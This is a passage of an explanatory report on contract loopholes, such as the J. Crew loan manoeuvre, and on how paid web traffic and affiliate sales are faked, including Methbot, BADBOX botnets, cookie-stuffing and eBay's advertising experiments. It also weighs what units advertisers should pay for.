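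She could also keep the pay at 0.4 and add a clause that forbids cheating. Since someone has to enforce the clause, this earns her 0.16 minus the cost of enforcement. It beats the higher pay only if enforcement costs less than 0.01.

Principals in the model judge whether cheating is possible by watching other people's agents. In the simplest version, each new principal sees whether one earlier agent cheated, but not what his contract said. If he cheated, she writes a tight contract. Suppose he didn't, and she was 90% sure beforehand that cheating was impossible. Where cheating is possible, half of the principals have tight contracts, so she would still have had a 50% chance of seeing an honest agent. Her confidence that cheating is impossible therefore rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 94.7%, which is just enough for her to choose a loose contract. If cheating is in fact possible,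 her agent cheats, and the next principal to observe him writes a tight contract. A principal who observes the agent under that contract sees no cheating and writes a loose one again.

Seeing more cases helps, but slowly. Even if each principal observes ten agents, about one in six principals still offers a loose contract when cheating is possible. If principals look only at their contemporaries, the whole population can swing between loose and tight contracts. Looking further back dampens the swings, because some of the older cases are likely to include cheating.

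The model gives a reason to ask about failures. A manager who comes from a successful rival may have seen only tight contracts at work and underestimate how much cheating they prevented, so someone from a firm that got cheated could know more. (Jehiel and Newman offer this as a prediction more than as hiring advice.)

In practice, principals can often read each other's contracts, which makes it harder to forget why a precaution is there. Jehiel and Newman find that if a tight contract could only mean that somebody had seen cheating, principals who read it would learn about the cheating and the loopholes would disappear. Loopholes survive when a clause could have several explanations. A rule against gathering in the coffee room, for example, might be meant to stop idle chat or to protect people from asbestos in the ceiling. One remedy is to record why each clause is in the contract, so that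 the next person to shorten it knows which problems might return.

There is some evidence that contract writers learn in roughly this way. In *Learning in Standard Form Contracts*, Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler (2024) followed changes in consumer contracts over seven years and found that sellers more often revised the terms they could learn from. Claims on a warranty, for example, show the seller what it costs, whereas some other terms give no such feedback. This supports the idea that people learn little from a term that never produces visible trouble. But in Jehiel and Newman's model principals eventually relax such terms, while these sellers were more inclined to leave them alone.

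### Loopholes in long contracts

Principals in Jehiel and Newman's model know every conceivable way to cheat and are unsure only which ones are real. But a long contract can contain a loophole that nobody has imagined. *Loopholes in Complex Contracts* (Ayotte and Badawi, 2024) describes a famous example involving the clothing retailer J. Crew. The case involved no measure, but the lenders were principals trying to control what a borrower did with their money.

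In 2014 J. Crew renegotiated a $1.5 billion loan, with its trademarks as part of the collateral. The agreement ran to 87,000 words. Its section on investments restricted where the company could move its assets, but allowed 21 classes of exception. One was meant to help J. Crew invest overseas without paying unnecessary tax. When the company got into difficulty, its advisers searched the agreement and noticed that J. Crew could combine this exception with others to "invest" its own trademarks in one subsidiary, which could then invest them in an "unrestricted" subsidiary outside the lenders' control.

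In 2016 the company began moving $250 million of trademarks this way and used them to back new debt. Holders of its unsecured bonds exchanged their bonds for the new debt, which gave them a claim on the trademarks ahead of the original lenders. The lenders went to court and the dispute ended in a settlement, so no judge decided whether the manoeuvre was allowed. Other distressed companies copied it.

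To find out why sophisticated lenders would sign a contract like this, Ayotte and Badawi simulated contracts with a genetic algorithm, a program that improves solutions by imitating natural selection. They chose it because lawyers work similarly: they tend to start from old contracts and keep the terms that seem to have worked.

An agent in the simulation moves around a board of 100 squares, some of which hold investments. A good investment adds 10 points to the contract's score and a bad one subtracts 40. Bad investments usually sit just to the east of good ones. A contract's terms can't refer to an investment's quality, but they can make use of this pattern. Each contract contains 128 instructions, one for each combination of what might be on the agent's square and the four around it. An instruction either tells him where to move or leaves him free, in which case he takes any investment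 he finds.

The program starts with 200 random contracts and runs each for 50 moves. It then builds the next generation by joining part of one contract to part of another, favouring those with high scores and occasionally changing an instruction at random. Ayotte and Badawi ran this for 300 generations and repeated the whole simulation 100 times. To see how much damage one mistake could do, they changed an instruction that usually keeps the agent away from a bad investment so that it left him free to make it.

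| Average per contract | Generation 50 | Generation 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Good investments taken | 1.32 | 2.95 |
| Bad investments taken | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Different squares visited | 12.9 | 20.2 |
| Score | 9.3 | 21.9 |
| Score after the mistake | −9.2 | −22.6 |

The early contracts keep the agent away from bad investments by hardly letting him move. A typical agent takes one good investment and then walks in a small square until his time runs out. Later contracts are better at steering him past bad investments, so they can let him move around more. He then encounters more situations, so more of the instructions matter and there are more places where an error would do harm. The same mistake also does more damage, losing 18.5 points in generation 50 and 44.5 in generation 300.

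Ayotte and Badawi attribute this to interactions between terms. When they made the later agents wander at random across empty areas instead of heading for the nearest investment, the loss from the mistake was 38.1 points. That accounts for only about a quarter of the increase, so the rest must come from other changes in the contracts.

The later contracts still score more than twice as well as the simple ones when nothing goes wrong, so a principal wouldn't necessarily want to go back. Nobody in the simulation looks for loopholes in advance, and Ayotte and Badawi acknowledge that real lawyers probably catch some of them. The simulation can show how fragile contracts become when people only copy what worked before, and copying is a common way to write contracts.

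Checking the contract for loopholes one clause at a time would probably have missed the J. Crew loophole, because it combined several permissions. A principal with a long contract should also start from the worst outcome, such as the collateral leaving the lenders' reach, and look for any series of permitted steps that leads there. A cap limits the damage from loopholes this search misses. J. Crew moved "only" $250 million because the agreement limited the size of its investments.

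### When to leave a loophole open

Even a clause that successfully closes a loophole makes the contract longer. The economist Eric Rasmusen argues that people leave terms out of contracts mainly because of the effort of reading them, since an extra sentence takes little effort to write. A clause that people don't read carefully may also give them false comfort. After J. Crew, lenders began asking for clauses known as J. Crew blockers. Spence's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of J.Crew Blockers* examined the blockers in European debt issued in 2025 and found at least one serious defect in 71% of those in high-yield bonds and 44% of those in loans. Some ban the transfer of trademarks to an unrestricted subsidiary but don't ban relabelling a subsidiary that already owns them as unrestricted. The American company Envision Healthcare had already used that gap. Investors in one of the 2025 loans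 had insisted on a blocker, but the one they got would still have let the borrower move its assets.

A long list of requirements can also imply that anything missing from it is allowed. In *Loopholes*, Chung and Fortnow tell an economists' legend about a man called Sanford who wrote an extremely detailed contract for a new house but forgot to mention the roof. The roof leaked, he refused to pay, and he lost in court. The judge reasoned that someone so thorough must have considered a leaky roof and decided it was acceptable.

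In Chung and Fortnow's model, adding a sentence saying that the list isn't complete makes no difference, because anyone can write such a sentence, including someone who had thought of everything. Leaving the contract short is a more believable sign that its author didn't foresee the problem, so it can be the better choice. Their result holds only under some conditions, and it assumes that judges consider what the author probably had in mind. It gives the shop a reason to avoid a long list of banned kinds of traffic if a short description of the visitors it wants would do.

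Such a description would be vague, but that may be useful. In *Optimally Vague Contracts and the Law*, Gennaioli and Ponzetto find that even with biased judges and opportunistic litigants, the best contract in their model contains vague clauses. The shop could write that it pays for "visitors with a genuine interest in its products", which covers tricks it hasn't thought of. But someone must be willing to enforce such a clause, and few shops would sue over a $500 bill. Vague clauses work better in large contracts, or where the shop can stop buying.

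A more detailed contract also leaves the agent less discretion, which he may need to do the job well even though he could use it to exploit the contract. Epstein's *Facilitating incomplete contracts* cites research in economics and psychology suggesting that highly specified contracts tend to stifle motivation and innovation, while looser ones can bring more effort and cooperation.

Lenders seem to have made this trade-off deliberately. *The Loan Market Response to Dropdown and Uptier Transactions* (Buccola and Nini, 2024) covers more than 600 loan contracts signed between 2016 and mid-2022. The only complete protection against the J. Crew manoeuvre is to ban unrestricted subsidiaries, but companies also use these for legitimate purposes, such as financing a fast-growing business separately. About half of the loans allowed them before J. Crew, and about half still did in mid-2022.

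Lenders reacted differently to a loophole that the bedding company Serta Simmons used in 2020. Serta got a bare majority of its lenders to approve new debt that ranked ahead of the old, and let only those lenders swap their old loans for it. About 40% of earlier loans had blocked this, mostly by accident, and within two years about 85% of new loans did. Buccola and Nini conclude that lenders can close a loophole quickly when they want to, and that they left the J. Crew route open because the flexibility was worth more than the protection.

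That inference is reasonable, though lenders did not always react so quickly. Clauses protecting trademarks and other intellectual property became common only in late 2020, more than three years after J. Crew and after several more deals like it. Inattention may explain some of the delay.

Finally, a principal can pay to prevent things that nobody would or could do. Jehiel and Newman call this a bureaucratic outcome. If every principal in their model starts out 90% sure that cheating is impossible, they can all keep offering the tight contract forever. No agent ever cheats, so nobody discovers whether the precaution is needed. Each principal earns 0.15, compared with an average of 0.1515 when some offer loose contracts and the others learn from the results. The difference is tiny with these numbers, but it grows as precautions become more expensive.

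A principal with several agents can run this experiment herself. If the shop buys from ten suppliers, it could let one of them run advertisements without approval, set a low cap on that supplier's monthly bill, and check what it starts to run. If that supplier stayed honest, this wouldn't prove that the rule is useless, since others may be less scrupulous or slower to notice the change. But if false promises appear within a month, the shop has learned that it should keep the rule and has lost little money.

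## How paid web traffic is faked

A shop that buys junk traffic will eventually notice that the visitors aren't buying anything. Many buyers of traffic never get this warning because they are websites that make their money by showing advertisements, not by selling to visitors. They earn something even from a visitor who leaves after five seconds.

### Who pays whom

An advertisement usually passes through several companies before it reaches a website. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018) of eight men for faking traffic briefly describes the trade. Websites that carry advertisements, called publishers, commonly sell the space by auction. The auction starts when someone opens a page and ends within milliseconds, before the page appears. Each display of an advertisement is called an *impression*.

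| Who | What it does | What it earns money on |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | Pays for the campaign | Sales to customers |
| Agency | Plans the campaign and buys the space | A fee, or a margin on space it resells |
| Buying platform | Bids in the auctions | A fee |
| Exchange | Runs the auctions for publishers | A fee |
| Publisher | Shows the advertisements | Impressions or clicks |
| Traffic supplier | Sends visitors to the publisher | Visits or clicks |

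If the visitors are fake, the advertiser loses money and almost everyone else gets paid. The platforms between advertisers and publishers charged about 26% of spending in early 2026, according to the *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), a quarterly audit by the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body. A platform that charges a percentage earns as much from a fake impression as from a real one, at least until someone demands a refund.

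The people who buy ad space often have poor incentives too. The ANA's *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023) found that buyers mainly tried to get the most impressions per dollar. It also warned that an agency reselling ad space it bought for itself does not have to act in the advertiser's interest unless the contract requires it.

The publisher is the advertiser's agent and the traffic supplier's principal. Unlike the shop, the publisher may want only visits it can sell, in which case convincing fakes will satisfy it.

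### Why a publisher buys visitors

Suppose a publisher buys visits for $0.01 each, shows ten advertisements per visit, and earns $2 per thousand impressions. Each visit brings in 10 × $0.002 = $0.02, twice its cost. A million visits would cost $10,000 and bring in $20,000.

Publishers are most tempted to buy traffic when they have promised more visitors than they have. For example, a publisher might sell an advertiser a million impressions for June and have delivered only 800,000 by the 28th. It can refund $400 and disappoint the client, or it can buy 20,000 visits for $200 and report that the campaign succeeded.

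The profit from a bought visit depends heavily on how many advertisements the page carries. With four, a visit that costs one cent brings in $0.008, so the publisher loses money unless its advertising space sells for a higher price. With twenty, the same visit brings in $0.04, so a site that is mostly advertisements can keep buying visitors at a profit.

The publisher may not know that the visitors are fake, since it may have ordered them from a reseller. But a low price is a clue, because a supplier with real, interested readers could sell them to a shop for five cents each.

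### From bored people to hijacked televisions

The visitors closest to real customers are people who came for the wrong reason, such as a sensational headline, an offer of a free phone, or a game's promise of extra lives for opening the page. A few might buy something. These visitors are fairly expensive because the supplier has to pay for the headline or the reward.

Pop-ups and forced redirects send people to pages they never chose to visit. For example, someone presses "play" on a pirated film and a second window opens with the publisher's page in it. Most people close it at once, but by then the advertisements may have loaded. This traffic is cheap because the person was already online for another purpose, and selling it gives the pirate site a second way to make money from the same visitor.

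Click farms pay people to open web pages and click on advertisements. Wages limit what a farm can profitably sell. At $2 an hour, a worker would have to make 200 visits an hour, or one every 18 seconds, for each visit to cost one cent in labour. Click farms therefore make more sense when each visit or click earns more. If an advertiser pays 50 cents per click and the farm gets all of it, four clicks cover an hour's wages.

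When a program in a data centre makes the visits, no one has to be paid to make them, and no person sees the advertisement. The program's main weakness is its location. Every device on the internet has an address, and registers show whether an address belongs to a household or a data centre. Few people shop from data centres, so visits from those addresses look suspicious.

Fake traffic can come from hijacked home devices. Malicious software on a computer, phone or television opens web pages where the owner can't see them. *Explaining botnet* (Rijo, 2026) notes that these requests come from a real device at a real household's address, so they pass checks that catch cruder programs. A network of such devices under one operator's control is called a *botnet*.

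Each device earns very little. The table shows the reported cost to advertisers divided by the number of devices. The figures come from Rijo for the first two networks and from the Justice Department for 3ve.

| Botnet | Devices | Cost to advertisers | Per device per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon (2013) | 120,000 | $6 million a month | $50 |
| ZeroAccess (2013) | 2 million | $2.7 million a month | $1.35 |
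| 3ve (2015–2018) | 1.7 million | $29 million in 34 months | $0.50 |

Faking traffic is profitable at 50 cents a month per computer because someone else bought the computer and pays for its electricity.

An operator can also rent the devices out. According to Rijo, access to one botnet cost $13.64 per five gigabytes. If a page and its advertisements use five megabytes, each visit costs about 1.4 cents. This is more than the one cent in the earlier example, but a publisher earning two cents a visit would still profit.

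### Methbot and 3ve

The best-documented case of data-centre traffic is Methbot, which ran from September 2014 to December 2016. Aleksandr Zhukov, a Russian living in Bulgaria, owned a company that posed as an advertising network, and other networks paid it to place advertisements with publishers. According to the indictment, the company instead rented more than 1,900 servers in Dallas and elsewhere and used programs to load the advertisements on mostly blank pages.

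These pages carried the addresses of more than 5,000 well-known websites, so both the publishers and the readers were fake. An advertiser's report would have listed respectable sites.

One member of the group told a colleague that the programs had to play each video for 60 to 90 seconds, because advertisers often refused to pay for shorter viewings. The 30-second rule in the shop's contract wouldn't have stopped these programs, since a program can be set to wait. The group also leased more than 650,000 internet addresses and falsely registered them as belonging to homes. It reduced the number of addresses in certain small towns to fit their populations.

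On one day in October 2016, Methbot's control panel recorded 442 million offers of advertising space, 16 million faked impressions and $56,000 in revenue. The revenue came to $3.50 per thousand impressions and about $29 per server, presumably much more than the cost of renting a server for a day.

Sergey Ovsyannikov, who ran networks of his own, was one of Methbot's customers. According to the indictment, he bought traffic he knew was fake and gave the sellers technical advice on making it pass as real. This makes sense for a principal who plans to resell the traffic, but not for one who wants readers.

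Prosecutors alleged that Ovsyannikov and two others then started a botnet version, 3ve, in December 2015. At one point it had access to more than 1.7 million infected computers, which loaded fake pages in hidden browsers. Its servers checked whether security companies had flagged a computer for advertising fraud. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*, businesses paid more than $7 million for Methbot's fake views and more than $29 million for 3ve's.

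A security company exposed Methbot in December 2016, and Methbot's operators deleted tens of thousands of emails. One of them admitted to associates that he had written code for the scheme and that "the companies that get fooled consider it fraud". In late 2018 police arrested Zhukov in Bulgaria, Ovsyannikov in Malaysia and a third defendant in Estonia, and the FBI took over 31 domains to shut down the botnets. The other five defendants were still at large when prosecutors announced the charges.

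A jury convicted Zhukov in 2021. The judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3,827,493, the U.S. Department of Justice reported. In May 2022 the United States recovered millions of dollars from the 3ve group. The news site CyberScoop described this as the Brooklyn prosecutors' largest recovery from a cybercrime up to then.

These penalties are severe, but they came slowly and reached only some of the people charged. 3ve kept running for almost two years after Methbot was exposed, although Ovsyannikov had worked with both.

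### Botnets made of television boxes

3ve's operators relied on infected computers. The criminals behind BADBOX 2.0 used an easier method, getting malicious software onto devices before customers had finished setting them up. In June 2025 the FBI warned that cheap streaming boxes, projectors and digital picture frames had arrived with the software installed or had downloaded it during set-up. Rijo reports that the botnet included 10 million televisions and made 5 billion requests for advertisements a week, about 70 a day from each device. In January 2026 the FBI and Google were still looking for the people who ran it, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a news site about computer crime.

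Alarum Technologies, an Israeli company listed on Nasdaq, owned NetNut, which sold access to home internet connections. Customers of such a service, known as a *residential proxy*, send their traffic through a stranger's home connection, so it appears to come from an ordinary household. In June 2026 several security firms linked NetNut to Popa, a botnet made up largely of television boxes. For four years Popa had relayed traffic connected with advertising fraud, account theft and the mass copying of websites.

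On July 2, 2026, the FBI, Google and other companies moved against the network. The FBI seized hundreds of domains, and Google disabled accounts that NetNut had used to control devices. Google estimates that the network had at least 2 million devices and that the operation cut off millions of them. Within a week, Alarum's shares had lost about two thirds of their value, KrebsOnSecurity reported. Alarum said it took the matter seriously and was cooperating. *FBI Probes Whether Alarum Unit Is Behind Co-Opted Home Devices* (Bleiberg, 2026) reported that the FBI was investigating whether Alarum's subsidiary had helped link up customers' devices.

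Nobody has published a figure for what advertisers lost through NetNut. Google's account focuses on hacking and espionage and doesn't mention advertising fraud. This is partly because a proxy company sells connections and its customers decide how to use them, so the same television could relay both fake clicks and stolen passwords.

That division of labour also makes the trade hard to stop. *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports that after Google acted in January against IPIDEA, NetNut's largest competitor, operators who had lost devices bought capacity from rivals and resold it. Removing one network may therefore raise the price of faking a household visitor for a while, but it doesn't remove the demand.

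New devices are also easy to find. The tracking company Spur found proxy software in 42% of apps for LG smart televisions and more than a quarter of those for Samsung's. Some owners volunteer their devices by installing apps that pay them a little for "unused bandwidth".

### Websites that exist for the advertisements

A publisher can do much the same thing legally by setting up a site full of clickbait, attracting real people to it cheaply and showing each of them as many advertisements as possible. The industry calls these *made-for-advertising* sites. The impressions are real, but hardly any of the visitors pay attention to the advertisements.

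The ANA's 2023 study covered 21 advertisers that spent $123 million on 35 billion impressions, bought through automated auctions on the open web. Made-for-advertising sites accounted for 21% of the impressions and 15% of the money. That works out to about $2.50 per thousand impressions, against about $3.80 on other sites. A buyer who wants the most impressions per dollar will therefore choose the worst ones, even if nobody deceives them. The average campaign ran on 44,000 websites, far too many for anyone to look through.

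After this study the share of spending fell sharply.

| Period | Made-for-advertising share of spending |
|---|---|
| 2023 study | 15% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 0.8% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.39% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.1% |

The figures aren't fully consistent. ANA (2025) gave a median of 0.8% for the second quarter, but its 2026 report puts the whole of 2025 between 0.4% and 0.6%. The later audits also cover different spending, since 47.5% of it went to internet-connected television by early 2026, but that can't explain the fall. Even if all the made-for-advertising money had been in the rest of the spending, its share there would have been only about 2%.

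A better reason for caution is that the advertisers volunteered for the audit. KampaignLab's *Ad Fraud and Made-for-Advertising Sites* (2026), an article on a marketing blog, credits the improvement to buyers who read the lists of where their advertisements had appeared and excluded the placements they didn't like. That is plausible, and encouraging for a principal with a tight budget. But the advertisers who took part are the ones most likely to read such lists, and nobody knows how the rest are doing.

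Publishers have meanwhile found it cheaper to fill pages with AI-generated content. TAG (2026), an industry group that fights advertising crime, worked with the ANA to measure this "AI slop", meaning pages mass-produced mainly to earn advertising money. They found that it took between 1.3% and 2.4% of advertising spending on the open web, about as much as made-for-advertising sites. Slop also does well on the usual measures, because people can see the advertisements and few of the visitors are fake, so an advertiser who paid only for visible impressions shown to real people would still be paying for it.

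### Why estimates of the losses differ so much

Estimates of the money lost to bad traffic can differ more than a hundredfold, even when they come from the same organisation. In 2025 the ANA put the "inefficiency gap" in automated advertising at $26.8 billion. In early 2026 it found that *invalid traffic*, the industry's term for activity that doesn't come from people with real interest, took 0.2% of spending. Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) reports that this had fallen to 0.1% by the second quarter. In the $88 billion market that the ANA described in 2023, 0.2% would be $176 million.

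Both figures could be right, because they count different things. The larger one includes advertisements that appeared where nobody could see them, or where nobody could measure whether anyone saw them. Most of these aren't fraud, though they may be a waste of money.

How large a fraud seems also depends on the unit used to measure it. On one day in October 2016, Methbot made 442 million fake requests, which led to 16 million fake impressions and brought in $56,000. BADBOX 2.0 made 5 billion requests a week. If these had turned into impressions at the same rate as Methbot's and sold at the same price, they would have brought in about $630,000 a week. The true figure could be several times higher, since television advertisements tend to cost more, but it would still be much less alarming than the number of requests.

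The ANA first estimated the waste on made-for-advertising sites at $13 billion by extrapolating the 15% from its sample to the whole $88 billion market. The sample covered about 0.14% of that market. It was also not random, because 67 companies had volunteered and only 21 overcame the legal and other obstacles to obtaining their own data. The calculation also counts every dollar spent on these sites as wasted, though some of their readers must have noticed an advertisement.

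KampaignLab points out that companies selling fraud detection write almost everything published on the subject. They know the most about it, but they also benefit when advertisers are frightened. White Ops, the security company that exposed Methbot, estimated at the time that the operation was making $3 million to $5 million a day. Prosecutors later put the total cost over more than two years at a little over $7 million. The operators' records for that October day show less than a fiftieth of the White Ops figure.

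The estimate for Chameleon also looks high. The analytics firm spider.io said that the botnet cost advertisers $6 million a month at an average of $0.69 per thousand impressions. Each of the 120,000 machines would have had to load more than 70,000 advertisements a month, or one every 36 seconds day and night. A program could do this, but it might have slowed the computers enough for their owners to notice.

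Low estimates are also biased, because a rate of invalid traffic includes only the fakes that somebody detected. In October 2016, Zhukov was delighted to find that one American security company's software didn't flag his traffic as fraudulent. In the ANA's audit for early 2026, the better-performing half of advertisers had more invalid traffic than the other half (0.5% of spending against 0.2%), probably because they could measure more of what they bought. They lost 8.1% of spending to impressions that nobody could measure, while the others lost 21.4%.

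Losses that prosecutors establish in court are the most reliable figures, but they are best read as a minimum because they cover only the schemes that investigators have caught and can trace. The market-wide total matters little to a particular advertiser, because the waste varies so much between buyers.

### When the visitor is an AI assistant

AI assistants that browse the web for their users don't fit these categories, under which any visitor who isn't a person counts as fake. Suppose someone asks an assistant to find a waterproof jacket for under $100, and it opens a dozen pages to compare prices. No human sees the advertisements on those pages, but nobody is cheating, and the assistant's user is much more likely to buy a jacket than a click-farm worker is.

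People disagree about whether advertisers should pay for such visits, and the answer probably depends on what is being measured. An impression is supposed to put a brand in front of a person, so there is a strong case for not counting impressions served to assistants. A purchase is worth the same to the shop whether a person or an assistant fills in the form. Clicks are harder to judge, because an assistant that clicks on an advertisement may be about to buy the product or may only be collecting prices.

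If visits by assistants don't count, publishers can reasonably complain that they pay to serve the page and earn nothing. But a rule that counts these visits would also let fraudsters claim that their programs in data centres are assistants. An advertiser who wants to pay for assistants' visits would need some way to check that a real customer had sent them.

### Paying by the stream

The same scheme works wherever people are paid by the number of anonymous visits. Music streaming services typically put much of their income into a pool and divide it by each track's share of plays. If the pool is $1 million and listeners play 250 million tracks, each play earns 0.4 cents. Someone who uploads his own music and has programs play it a million times would then collect about $4,000. The pool doesn't grow, so this money comes from the other musicians. Like the platforms that collect a fee on fake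 impressions, the service loses nothing directly.

A million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, so it is safer for a fraudster to spread them over thousands of songs, which AI can now generate cheaply. The streaming service Deezer, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), reported receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

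These tracks make up only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. Deezer labels the tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, which probably helps listeners who want to avoid them. These measures do much less against fraud, because a program that plays music for money is already set to play specific tracks.

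## Choosing what to pay for when buying traffic

An advertiser that keeps getting worthless visitors can stop paying for visits and instead pay for impressions (each time its advertisement appears), clicks, sign-ups or purchases, or only sales that would not have happened without the advertisement. Paying for sales fits the advertiser's goal better than paying for impressions, but sales figures take longer to arrive and the supplier carries more of the risk.

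### The same campaign under five units

Suppose a shop spends $10,000 with an honest supplier and makes $80 on each sale before the cost of advertising. The supplier shows the advertisement 5 million times. Four impressions in a thousand lead to a click, one click in twenty leads to a sign-up, and one sign-up in five leads to a sale. That makes 200 sales, but a quarter of the buyers would have bought anyway, so the advertisement caused only 150. The shop makes $12,000 on those sales, or $2,000 after paying the supplier.

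At the prices in the table, the honest supplier earns $10,000 whichever unit the shop pays for. The fifth column gives an estimate of what a dishonest supplier would spend to collect the same amount.

| Paid per | Number | Price each | What a dishonest supplier must produce | His cost | When the shop has the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impression | 5,000,000 | $0.002 | Page loads | $5,000 | Same day |
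| Click | 20,000 | $0.50 | Page loads with clicks | $200 to $5,000 | Same day |
| Sign-up | 1,000 | $10 | Completed forms | About $170 | Within days |
| Sale | 200 | $50 | A claim on someone else's sale | About $1,000 | A month or more, after returns |
| Incremental sale | 150 | $66.67 | A rigged comparison | Little, if he runs the test himself | After a test lasting weeks |

If a fake visit costs one cent and loads ten advertisements, faking 5 million impressions costs $5,000. An honest supplier paid by the impression bears little risk, because he earns the same however dull the advertisement is.

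A supplier can fake 20,000 clicks for $200 with a program that clicks on every visit, but no real audience clicks that often. To keep to the normal rate of four clicks per thousand impressions, the supplier has to fake all 5 million impressions as well, which brings his cost back to $5,000. Paying by the click also makes an honest supplier's income depend on how well the shop's advertisement attracts clicks. The shop, however, now has a reason to put off people who won't buy, perhaps by stating the price in the advertisement, whereas a shop that pays by the impression may as well attract every click it can.

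Sign-ups are the cheapest to fake relative to what they pay. A worker on $2 an hour who fills in twelve forms an hour costs about 17 cents per form, and could copy the names from a phone book. A fake sign-up costs about 170 times as much as a fake impression but pays 5,000 times as much. So a unit closer to the sale can be more profitable to fake, unless the shop makes the form harder to fake or waits to see who buys.

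Paying by the sale looks much safer, because the shop owes nothing until a customer has paid. This is the usual arrangement in *affiliate marketing*, where a website (the affiliate) earns a commission on purchases by people who follow its links. According to *Risk, Information, and Incentives in Online Affiliate Marketing* (Edelman and Brandi, 2015), paying this way lets merchants work with thousands of small websites they don't know, and lets an unknown website prove that its visitors are valuable.

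But an affiliate paid per sale loses money when the shop's checkout breaks, and a small affiliate's income also depends on luck. A website with 1% of the campaign would earn a guaranteed $100 if paid for impressions. If paid per sale, it would expect two sales but have about a 14% chance of making none.

### Taking credit for a sale

A dishonest affiliate can claim commission on a real sale that would have happened without him. Affiliate programmes usually recognise a referral by a *cookie*, a small file that the merchant or its network places in a visitor's browser when the visitor clicks on the affiliate's link. If the visitor buys something within a set period, often 7 to 30 days, the affiliate gets the commission. *Cookie-stuffing* means placing the cookie when the visitor hasn't clicked on the link.

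Suppose an affiliate pays websites $1 per thousand page views to carry hidden code that does this. If one in 5,000 of their visitors was going to buy from the shop that month anyway, a million cookies cost $1,000 and earn 200 commissions of $50, or $10,000. The scheme breaks even when one visitor in 50,000 was already going to buy. eBay was an ideal target because it sold to a larger share of the public than that. Most small shops sell to a smaller share, so they are fairly safe from cookies scattered at random.

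Shawn Hogan ran a network that placed banner advertisements on independent websites. According to his indictment, he changed its code so that visitors' browsers requested eBay's home page in the background, just to collect the cookie. eBay paid affiliates as much as $35 for a new user who registered and placed a bid within 30 days, plus a share of its revenue from purchases in the first week. It paid Hogan more than $15 million in 2006 and 2007, making him its highest-paid affiliate.

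Brian Dunning, who was in second place, gave away two small applications that people could add to their web pages. One showed where visitors to a MySpace profile were, and the other showed who was linking to a blog. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Laguna Niguel Man Receives Fifteen-Month Prison Term For Defrauding eBay*, anyone who opened a page containing either application received Dunning's cookie without clicking on anything or seeing anything from eBay.

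Both men allegedly avoided placing cookies in areas where they thought eBay, its affiliate network and their investigators worked. Hogan also told the FBI that he used each internet address only once, so an investigator who repeated a test would find nothing. Both pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Dunning got 15 months in prison, and Hogan got five months and a $25,000 fine, according to MarTech's *Top eBay Affiliate Sentenced To 5 Months In Prison For Wire Fraud*.

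This was fabrication, since the cookie falsely recorded a referral, but the purchases were real, which makes it hard to say how much eBay lost. Edelman and Brandi put its losses to the two men at $21 million, roughly everything it paid them. Prosecutors and Dunning agreed for sentencing that only $200,000 to $400,000 of his $5.2 million, or 4% to 8%, was fraudulent. That figure was negotiated and may well be too low, but some of Dunning's visitors may have clicked on a real link, and their cookies would have looked the same as the others.

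Others copied or sold the method. According to Edelman's *Affiliate Fraud Litigation Index*, a man named Kennedy sold a cookie-stuffing program called Saucekit, and one of his customers was making nearly $10,000 a month. Kennedy went to prison for six months and had to repay eBay about $408,000.

The definition of a sale can contain a loophole too. The brothers Andrew and Allen Chiu noticed that the department store Nordstrom paid commission even on orders it cancelled. Nordstrom had banned them as customers, so they could be confident it would cancel theirs. They placed 4,000 orders worth about $23.7 million through a website that shares its commissions with shoppers, and collected about $1.1 million without buying anything. They each got two years in prison.

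Affiliates have less blatant ways of claiming credit. Some register misspellings of a shop's web address and forward people who mistype it. Others distribute "loyalty" software that offers rebates and claims a commission whenever a user visits a shop, sometimes even one who never registered for the rebates. Still others buy search advertisements on the shop's own name, which reach people already looking for it. Many companies buy these advertisements themselves.

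### eBay switches off its search advertisements

eBay was one of them. Someone who searched for "ebay shoes" would see a paid link to eBay and, just below it, a free one. eBay paid for each click on the paid link, and many of those clicks led to purchases, so the advertisements appeared to work very well.

In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015), Blake, Nosko and Tadelis tested whether eBay's search advertisements brought in visitors who would not have come otherwise. eBay paused its advertisements on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine for searches that included its name, and kept them running on Google for comparison. 99.5% of the lost traffic came back through the free links. eBay had been paying for visitors it could have had for free, and these advertisements had no measurable short-term benefit.

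Searches that don't mention eBay, such as "used guitar", are a harder case, because eBay might not appear near the top of the free results. For these searches, Blake and colleagues switched the advertisements off in randomly chosen American metropolitan areas and left them on in others. Sales hardly changed. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) reports from an early version of the study that the advertisements produced about 0.44% of sales, give or take 1.2 points.

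The usual method, comparing sales with advertising spending, gives a return of more than 4,000%, or more than 1,600% after adjusting for season and region. The experiment gave −63%, meaning that eBay lost 63 cents of every dollar it spent. The usual method went wrong because people click on more advertisements when they are already in the mood to shop, so spending and sales rise together. The exact loss is less certain. The early version of the paper estimated it at 68%, with a margin of error that included a 16% profit. The range in the published version includes only losses, but the smallest is close to zero.

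The advertisements influenced new and infrequent users, but most of the money went on frequent users, who would have come anyway. A less famous company could get a better result, since its customers may not know its name and its free links may be on the fifth page of search results. Still, eBay's experience is a good reason for any company to test its advertisements before believing a return of 1,600%.

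### How big a holdout test has to be

eBay measured the *incremental effect*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the advertising. A shop can measure it with a *holdout test*, which keeps the advertisement from a randomly chosen group and compares total sales to each group. Total sales are the same whoever claims credit for them, so stuffed cookies don't affect the result.

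Suppose the shop picks 200,000 people and makes half of them eligible to see the $10,000 campaign. Those 100,000 people make 500 purchases and the other half, the holdout group, makes 350, so the campaign caused about 150 purchases. The supplier credits it with 200 in its report.

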